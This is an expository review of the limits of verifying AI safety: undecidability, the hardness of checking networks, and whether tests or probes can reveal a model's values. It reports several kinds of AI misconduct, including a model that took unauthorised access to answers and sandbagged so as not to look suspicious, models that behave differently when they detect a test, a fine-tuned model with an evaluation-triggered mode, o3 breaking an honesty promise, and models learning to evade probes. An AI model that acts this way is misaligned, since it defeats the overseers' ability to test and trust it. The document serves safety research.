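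Gumbau Mezquita doubts that finiteness helps. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can confirm all and only the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. He infers that nobody can certify safety for all finite hardware configurations at once, and argues that an AI that rewrites itself needs a guarantee this broad because it might turn into any of them. But the theorem applies only when there is no upper limit on the size of the structures. A system confined to a machine with *m* bits stays within the same 2^*m* states however often it rewrites its code, because the code occupies some of those bits. The theorem becomes relevant only if the system can keep acquiring memory.

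### Which rules evidence can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) works out in detail what a checker can and cannot do. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The paper considers three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, called "opening the safe"; what it publishes must not depend on a secret; and it must eventually answer every request. The gatekeeper must back each verdict with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

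If programs may run without limit, every violation of the rule against opening the safe has a certificate. The certificate is the number of steps the program takes to open the safe, and anyone can check it by running the program that long. But no system of certificates covers every program that obeys the rule. This follows from the same reduction from the halting problem that Alfonseca and colleagues used for harm. Many programs that obey the rule still have certificates, such as those that contain no instruction for opening the safe.

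The other two rules are harder to check, because certificates can cover neither all the violations nor all the compliant programs. Two published reports that agree so far may differ on the next line, and if one has stopped growing, an observer cannot tell whether it is finished or just slow. A program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next one, and an unanswered request may still be answered later.

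Pérez-Acle proves that all three results have the same cause. Certificates can cover every program that satisfies a condition on visible behaviour only if a finite record of what each program has done is enough to show that it satisfies the condition, whatever it does later. For example, a finite record can show that a program has opened a safe, but not that it never will. He advises rule-writers to require visible acts where they can, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. Such requirements help with auditing but do not replace prohibitions, because a program can still do harm after signing a statement.

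One of his examples resembles the program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, but its safety depends on a question that is still open. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is therefore safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that no such number exists, is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million steps, and it passed every time. He also tested a program that opens the safe if it finds a square number of at least one million, and it failed at step 1,001.

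A longer rulebook would still miss some safe programs. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it fails to approve. The program searches for a certificate from the rulebook that it is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore approve an unsafe program, which this rulebook never does, so the search fails and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

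### A time limit makes everything checkable, at a price

Operators usually limit how long a program may run. If the limit is *T* steps, a gatekeeper can settle all three rules for any fixed number of requests by running the program for *T* steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can always get the answer sooner by reading the code.

His proof gives a deadline to Contrary, the program that does the opposite of what its checker predicts. Contrary runs the gatekeeper's checker on its own text. If the verdict is "permitted", it opens the safe; if it is "forbidden", it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives in time for Contrary to act on it is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly *T* steps on this program, although the program is only a few hundred characters long.

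So in the worst case, an infallible check before running a program takes about as long as running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the operator can block the forbidden operation. A checker that is always faster must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer. Pérez-Acle also shows that an infallible checker for programs with *m* bits of memory needs roughly *m* bits itself, so a small device cannot infallibly check programs that run on much larger ones.

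Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was always right. The other seven were faster, and at every time limit each was wrong about the program written against it. One of them ran the program for half the time, another searched its text for the forbidden operation, and another tossed a coin.

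One of the seven checkers rejected every program. It was wrong about the program written against it, which did nothing and was therefore harmless. This mistake would have hurt nobody, so it hardly counts as a defeat for someone who cares only about keeping the safe shut.

### What a conservative checker can guarantee

A conservative checker takes advantage of this difference between mistakes, rejecting some safe programs so that it never approves an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle describes what it can achieve by separating the programs a gatekeeper *must* admit from those it merely *may* admit. If *O* is the set of programs it must admit, *P* the set of all permitted programs and *A* the set it actually admits, then the gatekeeper does its job if

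*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

which means that *A* contains everything in *O* and nothing outside *P*. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set fits between *O* and *P*. For instance, if the gatekeeper only has to admit programs that load a number and return it, it can recognise them by their form and reject everything else. If it has to admit every safe program, no such set exists, and the original impossibility returns.

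Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs a cautious checker rejects, using very small machines that he could classify exactly. A checker that rejected every machine containing the forbidden operation admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. This is a very crude rule, and a better one would admit more. Still, the figures suggest that a simple conservative rule rejects a larger share of safe programs as the programs become more complicated.

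### Random programs are a poor stand-in for trained models

Random programs rarely behave like programs written to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within the first few steps. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program of length 4 but missed 30.2 per cent of those of length 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

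Longer tests did not remove every kind of error. At 4,096 steps, the test for leaking secrets still rejected up to 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs. These programs publish the same endless sequence whatever the secret is, but at different speeds, so the two reports differ in length no matter when the test stops.

A moderately long test may not be enough for a trained model. Nobody had selected the random programs for their behavior, whereas developers keep a model because it did well in their tests. They correct the failures that show up early, so the remaining failures tend to be ones the tests did not reveal. A trained model may also be able to respond to being tested, which the random programs could not do.

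The safety simulation also differs from the problem of checking a language model. Each program ran once, from one fixed input, and the only uncertainty was how long to wait. A language model computes each piece of its answer in a limited number of steps, but people can give it an astronomical number of different prompts. Checking it therefore means finding out which prompts lead to harm, and running it longer on a single prompt would not show that.

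Trained models don't closely resemble the hostile programs either, because nobody designed the models to contradict a particular checker. Pérez-Acle says his simulations don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave.

### The cost of checking a neural network

For an ordinary neural network, whose input has a fixed size, the obstacle is computing time, not undecidability. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given pattern of which units output zero, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether that formula allows a forbidden output. But *n* units have up to 2^*n* such patterns, and a bad input could belong to any of them.

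In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that anyone can quickly check a proposed bad input. They showed how to turn any logic puzzle made up of conditions such as "A or B or not C" into a network that can give a forbidden output exactly when some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies all the conditions. A fast method for checking every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

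Narrow networks are still hard to check. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete when each layer has only four units, if the number of layers is unlimited. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves this even for networks whose only input is a number between 0 and 1. The problem is still hard when the checker only has to distinguish networks whose output reaches 0 from networks whose output never falls below ½, so allowing a margin for error doesn't always help.

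Results for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are more pessimistic. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study simplified transformers in which each attention step looks at one position in the text. They prove that the memory needed to decide whether two such transformers always behave alike can grow exponentially with the transformers' size. They still encourage researchers to try practical verification methods, because the result describes only the worst cases.

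### Three properties, of which a checker can have two

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) applies these results to alignment. A checker is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only moderately with the size of the system. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is widely accepted, no checker can have all three properties, but checkers can have any two. An exhaustive solver is sound and complete but may take exponentially long. A conservative checker is sound and tractable but incomplete. Agarwal puts today's safety benchmarks in the remaining group, which is tractable but may approve a misaligned system.

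Agarwal also cites Rice's theorem for architectures that can carry out any computation. Language models in use have a limited context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and limited numerical precision, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Agarwal acknowledges this and treats NP-hardness as the relevant obstacle.

A second argument in the paper is less convincing. Suppose one system says "yes" to every number between 0 and 1 that is above 0.04, and another says "yes" to every number above 0.06. If an aligned system must say "yes" to at least 95 per cent of the numbers, only the first is aligned. The systems differ only between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who never tries a number in that range cannot tell them apart. Agarwal concludes that no tractable checker can be both sound and complete, however powerful its other methods, but the argument applies only to checkers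 that test a system from outside. Someone who opened the first system and read the number 0.04 would know that it was aligned.

Agarwal demonstrates conservative checking on a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The checker, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. It never certifies anything false, but its ranges can be too wide because it doesn't account for how values depend on one another. If two units both carry the same number *x* between 0.5 and 1 and the network subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5. Agarwal's checker certified squares covering up to 49 per cent of the region and was inconclusive about larger ones.

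The remaining 51 per cent is not evidence of a general limit. The trained network scored only 95 per cent on a grid of test points, so it may really fail in places. An exact check would also be easy. Each of the 32 units switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, so a computer would need to solve at most 529 small problems. Exact checks can take exponential time in the worst case, but this network is far from that case.

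### What "worst case" leaves open

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that checking safety is intractable even if people tolerate some errors. It proves that checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete. This is the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems where a single example, here a harmful input, can prove that the answer is no. The result extends to imperfect safety only if the tolerated error rate is smaller than the lowest rate an imperfect system could have, which amounts to tolerating no errors. For a system with 300-bit inputs, all equally likely, that lowest rate is one in 2³⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁹⁰.

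Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion for powerful systems and says that this is in the intractable range. The theorem does not support this, because one in a billion is far more than one in 10⁹⁰, and the gap widens as inputs get longer. If three billion random trials produced no failures, an engineer could be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below one in a billion. That would be expensive but possible in principle. The more serious problem is that the trials would have to resemble real use, and nobody can guarantee that for a system that many people are trying to misuse.

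Yao argues that we can't rely on typical cases being easier. A capable AI searches for unusual ways to achieve its goals, so it may find the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to worry about the worst *input* to a system, but the hardness theorems are about the worst *system* for a checker to analyse. If an attacker can quickly find a harmful input to a network, a verifier might too. For the theorems to support the argument, Yao would need to show that making an AI more capable also makes it harder to analyse. That may be true, but the theorems do not establish it.

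People can also create hard cases deliberately. Yao describes a system with a hidden trigger that nobody could find without breaking the cryptography protecting it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters on a model's inputs or outputs cannot always reliably block harmful content.

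Großmann accepts that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to check, but he considers them the right standard for anyone who promises a *general* guarantee. This is fair, because a method that is claimed to work for every network must work for the worst one. A developer who wants to certify only one network can choose a design that is easy to analyse.

### Working with undecidability

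Computer security has had an undecidability theorem since 1984, when Fred Cohen, one of the first people to experiment with computer viruses, proved that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. His argument resembles the one about Contrary. It uses a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as clean.

Companies began selling antivirus software a few years later, and it became a large industry. The software looks for pieces of known viruses and for suspicious behaviour. It misses some new viruses and blocks some harmless programs, and virus writers keep altering their code to get past it. The industry shows that an imperfect detector can be worth having, though this doesn't refute Cohen's theorem. How far this applies to AI depends on how much damage a miss could do. A company can usually restore its files from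 a backup after a virus, but no backup could reverse a catastrophe caused by AI.

Where a mistake would be more serious, engineers reject a program unless they have evidence that it is safe. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could crash the machine or take it over. A system called eBPF checks each program first and admits only those it can establish will finish and stay within the memory they are allowed to use. It rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite until they pass. Conservative checking is practical here because the programmers cooperate with the checker, whereas Cohen's virus writer works against it.

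Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in the 1990s, requires the supplier to attach to each program a proof that it obeys the rules. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Pérez-Acle points out that such a system must still exclude infinitely many safe programs, because they have no proof to attach. This matters little if useful programs can be written in a form that is easy to prove safe.

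The best-known proof about a substantial piece of software concerns seL4, an operating system kernel. A team used computer assistance to prove that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. The kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and the proof has about 165,000 (Donaldson, 2026, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*). When the team added one feature, updating the proof took about a person-year. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the team was proving something about one program that it had designed with the proof in mind.

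Such proofs are getting easier to produce. Donaldson, who moved from verification to testing after years of struggling to make formal methods work on large programs, says that the AI models of late 2025 were suddenly much better at writing formal proofs. With AI help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. Nobody has to trust the AI, because Lean checks the proof. Donaldson does not expect AI to make exhaustive checking tractable, since a cleverer model does not reduce the number of states a system can be in. He also warns that a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in the specification.

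### Why this does not yet carry over to large trained networks

Researchers do verify neural networks, but mostly small ones and for narrow properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has more than a thousand times as many. An AI model, Claude, wrote almost all of the contest's second-place tool in two months.

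There are other differences besides size. The contest included two transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, which their designers had made unusually shallow and narrow so that verification tools could handle them. They classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. The task was to prove that changing every colour value in a picture by at most 1/255 would not change the classification. A proof would guarantee this, but it would not show that the classification was right.

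Language models add a further complication because they choose each piece of text partly at random and feed it back in as input. *BEAVER* (2025) notes that existing network verifiers cannot handle this combination and proposes a method that examines every output whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. An operator can then bound the chance that the model breaks a rule on a given prompt, if the rule can be stated precisely.

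Nobody can yet do that for harm. The seL4 team could write down what the kernel should do in each situation, but no comparable document defines a harmful answer. Keystone, a project that Donaldson has joined, aims to prove that the software that runs language models computes exactly what it should. Its specification is clear, because the network's parameters and the preceding text determine the calculation mathematically. A successful proof would guarantee that the computer runs the network correctly, but it would still hold if the network gave dangerous advice.

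Researchers have tried to replace the missing definition with examples. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) verifies classifiers that flag harmful requests to a language model. It represents harm as regions around harmful examples in the classifier's internal representations, and checks whether the classifier flags everything in those regions. The proof does not cover types of harm missing from the examples, or any stage of the classifier except the last. An error in an earlier stage could place a harmful request outside the regions, and the proof would still be valid.

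Writing specifications is hard even for ordinary software. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the effort it takes as the main constraint on the use of verification. It also points out that the usual tools check a program against its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that when AI models translate instructions into formal language, the results usually have the correct form but often the wrong meaning. "Guaranteed Safe AI" is a proposal to combine a safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Großmann points out that its guarantees would hold only if the specification and the world model were right.

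Engineers can still prove things about the software around a network. If an AI agent can make payments only through a small program that refuses any amount above a limit, a proof about that program covers every payment, whatever the network does. This works for rules that apply to one action at a time. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, monitoring agents while they run is the only approach with demonstrated use in commercial products, and its guarantees cover only the next step or the next few steps. In one study the survey covers, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely.

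## The argument that testing can never reveal an AI's values

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave well, so developers mostly test models and watch what they do. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that tests can never show which rule a model has learned. He presented the argument in the journal AI & Society and summarised it for Scientific American in January 2025.

Arvan compares two models. One has learned to always tell humans the truth. The other has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie to achieve its goals. The two behave identically until that moment, so Arvan concludes that no research could tell them apart before it was too late. The date has passed without any machine taking over, but the argument works equally well with a later date.

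### Four premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers can observe a model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet.
2. Whatever they observe, infinitely many misaligned rules fit the observations as well as the aligned rule does.
3. If two rules fit the observations equally well, nobody has good reason to prefer one of them.
4. Nobody can reliably align a model without good reason to believe that it has learned an aligned rule.

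Nobody can therefore reliably align a model.

The first two premises are true of a model's behaviour. People can give a chatbot any text they can think of, and Arvan points out that no safety test has given a model real power over humanity, such as control of critical infrastructure. Anyone can invent a rule that fits the results so far by adding an exception for a case nobody has tried. Arvan extends this reasoning to research on models' internal workings, because researchers can observe a network's activity only in the situations they try.

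Arvan does not state the third premise, but the conclusion depends on it. The premise is false as a general principle, because people often have good reason to prefer one of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well, as a famous puzzle about emeralds shows.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald a miner digs up after that date.

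According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that learning from experience requires distinguishing properties that people can project onto new cases from those they can't. Goodman thought that "green" can be projected because people have used it in so many past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this solution is inadequate. Few philosophers doubt that it is right to expect new emeralds to be green, though they still disagree about why.

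Arvan's two rules have the same structure as green and grue. Every inspection of a bridge to date also fits the rule "stand until 2030, then collapse", and everything a loyal friend has done so far also fits the rule "be loyal until 2030". If the third premise were true, we could not trust the bridge or the friend, so the argument proves too much.

It would also undermine Arvan's own remedy. He recommends that societies use police, military and social practices to reward good conduct by AI and deter bad conduct, as they do with people. But all the evidence that deterrence works comes from the past, so it also fits the rule "respond to deterrence until 2030".

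### How a trained model differs from an emerald

A defender of Arvan could drop the third premise and argue instead that strange rules are more likely in AI than in nature. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, takes this approach. It argues that we can safely rely on the simplest explanation of gravity but not of language models, because training can have complicated effects that nobody intended.

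Neural networks do sometimes learn rules that break down where their training examples stop. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, discuss this using an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit an operation called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

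Quus gives 5 as the answer for 68 and 57, where addition gives 125. When Barman and colleagues tested models on addition, the models were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on but failed abruptly on longer ones. Many of the six remedies the researchers examined from earlier work helped with longer numbers, but none eliminated the abrupt failure.

So a neural network could realistically learn a rule like quus, whereas nobody seriously expects blue emeralds. But the researchers found the problem by running an ordinary test with longer sums. They recommend also testing whether a model can form a general rule and apply it to new cases. Those tests are finite too, so a sceptic could invent another version of quus to fit them.

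Arvan also argues that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because many more misaligned rules fit the evidence. Counting the rules can't establish this because, as Arvan acknowledges in Scientific American, infinitely many aligned rules fit the evidence too. For example, one aligned rule is to tell the truth until 2030 and then to tell it in shorter sentences.

Infinitely many rival rules can also share a small total probability. Suppose someone assigns a probability of ½ to the rule "always tell the truth", ¼ to a rule that switches to lying in the first year, ⅛ to one that switches in the second year, and so on. After three years without a switch, the probability of "always tell the truth" rises to 8/9. Other starting probabilities would give other results, and choosing sensible ones requires evidence about what training tends to produce.

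Another difference from emeralds is that developers have a complete description of the model. Once training ends, the model's parameters determine how probable it makes each possible next word after any given text. The model learns the date only from its input, so a tester can write "2030" in the prompt today. The information developers have now therefore determines how the model will behave in 2030, but discovering that behaviour is intractable because there are far too many texts to try. This is true only while nobody retrains the model, and the tester's imitation of 2030 has to be convincing.

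Evidence can also come from sources other than testing, such as mathematical proof. A reply to the LessWrong question gives the example of the chipmaker Intel, which spent $475 million on a recall in 1994 because its Pentium processor made mistakes in division. Testing a divider on every pair of 64-bit numbers would take about 3 × 10³⁸ trials. Intel turned to mathematical proof and, according to the reply, avoided another major recall over a design mistake for the next thirty years. But Intel's engineers designed the circuit themselves, whereas nobody chooses a language model's parameters one by one.

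### Systems that can recognise a test

The comparison with bridges has a weakness, because a bridge behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Arvan notes that language models can tell when someone is testing them and may give the responses they predict will satisfy the tester. If so, good results may show only that the model recognised the test.

Even a simple machine can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in millions of its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only while a test was running. Repeating the same laboratory test would not have exposed the problem. Researchers noticed it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

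There is good evidence that recent language models behave differently when they see signs of a test, which is called evaluation awareness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. One of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of grading, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned it.

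### A theorem about hypotheses that tests cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes the concern about evaluation awareness precise. He represents each hypothesis about what a system has learned as θ, which specifies how the system behaves in every possible interaction, tested or not. This behaviour may depend on a signal, such as the wording of the instructions, that carries some information about whether a test is under way. Evaluation awareness doesn't require intent, so a model that gets confused when the usual test format is missing also counts as evaluation-aware.

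Two hypotheses, θ and θ′, are indistinguishable under a set of tests if

*P*<sub>θ</sub>(*D*) = *P*<sub>θ′</sub>(*D*)

for every record *D* that the tests could produce, where *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*D*) is the probability of that record if θ is true. The theorem has three conditions:

- The tests cover only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible hypotheses include some on which behaviour depends on the signal.
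- At least two hypotheses agree in all the tested interactions and disagree in others.

Under these conditions, no test in the set can distinguish those two hypotheses. Each action in each tested interaction has the same probability under both hypotheses, so each possible record of the tests does too.

The argument depends mostly on the third condition, which a bridge could also satisfy. A bridge with a hidden crack might behave exactly like a sound one under every load the inspectors try, but they could then try a heavier load. If an AI system recognises tests, however, a new test may produce the same good behaviour as the old ones, so adding more tests that the system can recognise may not help. Evaluation awareness therefore gives a reason to take the rival hypothesis seriously, while Goodman's puzzle gives no such reason to take blue emeralds seriously.

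Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result and that good test results do not imply deception. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely the bad hypothesis is.

He illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing pools of lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always mark the safe route, but in use they are present only half the time. One version of the agent always avoids the lava. The other avoids it when it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut. Over 100,000 runs each, the first version failed 0.009 per cent of the time in the tests and the second 0.008 per cent, a difference well within chance. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

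Another result in the same paper suggests a remedy. Let *V* be the largest gap between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in real use, and let *I* be the amount of information the signal carries about which of the two is happening. If both are equally common, then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

If the signal carries no information, the system must behave in use as it does in tests. If the signal lets the system guess correctly about 54 per cent of the time, *I* is about 0.005 bits and the gap is at most 10 percentage points. A gap of that size would still be far too large for a catastrophic action, but testers gain something by making tests harder to recognise. They cannot do this for every situation. For example, nobody can safely give a model real control of a power grid to see what it does, and the model might recognise a simulation.

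### A language model with two modes

To show that real language models can satisfy the theorem's conditions, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters on roughly 1,500 examples. The model was trained to answer any request with a label meaning "refuse" if the instructions said that an evaluation was under way, and to answer the same request with a label meaning "comply" if they said that it was in real use. It chose the right label every time on new requests.

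The model became much less reliable when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions. In 2,880 of these trials, it gave the right label only 15.9 per cent of the time and neither label two-thirds of the time. Of its 459 correct answers, 458 were refusals during an evaluation. It complied only once in the 1,440 trials in which the instructions indicated real use. The model had apparently learned to react to particular wording rather than to the difference between a test and real use.

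Santos-Grueiro presents the experiment only as proof that such a model can exist. A tester who always included the evaluation message would never have seen the other mode, but one who tried the message about real use would have found it at once. He also argues that the ease of training the model undermines the hope that learning naturally favours simple, consistent rules. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a rule with two modes when the examples require one, but not how often such rules arise when nobody is trying to produce them.

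### When a passed test is evidence

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how much a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose an engineer puts the odds that a model is secretly misaligned at 1 to 99, a probability of 1 per cent. After any new evidence,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the model is misaligned) / (probability of the evidence if it is aligned).

If both kinds of model are certain to pass every test, the fraction is always 1, so odds that start at 1 to 99 are still 1 to 99 after a million passed tests.

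But this happens only if the misaligned model never fails a test. If it fails one test in a thousand, independently of the others, it has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of passing 5,000 in a row. An aligned model that never fails would certainly pass them all, so 5,000 passes would lower the odds of misalignment to about 1 to 14,700. Santos-Grueiro's result is therefore fragile under the slack test, because even a small difference in behaviour lets evidence accumulate.

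Evidence of another kind could move the odds even if the misaligned model never slipped. Suppose the engineer has a probe, a program that reads the network's internal activity. It raises an alarm for 90 per cent of misaligned models and, by mistake, for 5 per cent of aligned ones. The probability that it stays silent is 10 per cent for a misaligned model and 95 per cent for an aligned one. A silent probe therefore changes the odds to

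(1/99) × (0.10/0.95) ≈ 1/940,

or about 1 to 940. An alarm would have multiplied the odds by 18, raising the probability of misalignment from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent.

For this to work, the internal activity of the two kinds of model must differ in some of the interactions the engineer examines, even though their outputs are the same. Santos-Grueiro gives this as the condition under which internal evidence can distinguish hypotheses that behaviour cannot. The probe's error rates must also hold for the model being tested. Engineers can measure those rates on models they have deliberately made misaligned, but a model that became misaligned in another way might have different internal activity.

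The probe must also keep working on a model that has learned to avoid setting it off, perhaps through training against the probe. If its detection rate fell to 5 per cent, the same as the false alarm rate, its silence would leave the odds unchanged. A second silent probe would lower the odds to about 1 to 8,900, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Running the same probe twice on the same activity adds no evidence. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* advises against relying on such methods because of their weaknesses.

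The starting odds matter too. Someone as pessimistic as Arvan might start at 99 to 1 in favour of misalignment, and after a probe that detects nothing, would still think misalignment about ten times as likely as alignment.

### Telling goals apart from mistakes

The rival hypotheses so far all predict different behaviour in some situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider rivals that predict the same behaviour in every situation. They conclude that even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not work out what the person wants without making further assumptions.

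In their model, a reward function *R* scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, including mistakes. The observer knows the behaviour, π, and looks for a planner and reward function that together produce it, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. For example, if a mother always loses to her daughter at chess, she may want to win but play badly, or she may want to lose and choose moves that achieve it.

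Some of the possible explanations are absurd:

- She wants nothing, and makes her moves regardless.
- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and always succeeds.
- She hates every move she makes, and always chooses the one she likes least.

Every reasonable explanation also has an opposite. If the reasonable pair is (*p*, *R*), the opposite is (−*p*, −*R*), which describes a person who wants the reverse of everything in *R* and plans for the reverse of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same.

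Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By this measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The opposite explanation is about as simple as the reasonable one, since it adds only two minus signs.

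They also argue that the reasonable explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, it has to include how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. This last step is a conjecture. The other results depend on using a programming language that does not artificially favour one explanation, and there is no agreed definition of such a language.

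The same reasoning applies to an AI system, but it matters less for safety than it may seem to. The observer in this argument can already predict everything the person will do. Someone who could predict an AI system's behavior that completely could check the predictions for harm without knowing the system's goals. Telling goals from mistakes matters when someone wants to improve the system, because better planning would make a well-meaning but clumsy assistant more useful, whereas it could make a malicious but incompetent one dangerous.

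With extra assumptions, an observer can work out much of what behaviour alone leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who showed that if an agent plans perfectly, an observer who sees it act in a wide enough range of environments can work out its goals, apart from differences of scale that do not affect its choices. Other researchers assume that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. This assumption fits some data well but can mislead an observer when people repeat the same mistake. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sightedness.

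A later method begins with a planner that makes only random mistakes and adjusts it to fit someone whose mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as a promising first try. They call such starting points "normative assumptions" because observation alone cannot supply them. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise says that choosing between rival explanations of a network's inner workings requires more assumptions.

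### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Researchers can copy an AI model, change what each copy treats as true, and compare the results, which nobody can do with a person. Højmark and colleagues used this method to separate two motives that normally produce the same behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell the two motives apart by watching the model.

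The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. For any one style, the researchers calculated

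(how often the model uses it when the grader prefers it) − (how often it uses it when users prefer it).

A positive result means the model follows the grader, and a negative result means it follows users. The researchers converted the rates to a logarithmic scale when combining tasks.

The researchers used documents because a model might not believe an odd claim in a prompt, or might treat it as a test. When they stated the two preferences directly to GPT-5.5, for example, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code that users would want.

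Describing only one party's preference had not worked either. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership supported European law and adopted the style. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

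They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish its work only by breaking that promise. This time the documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as having different preferences, one for honesty and the other for task completion. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

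| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

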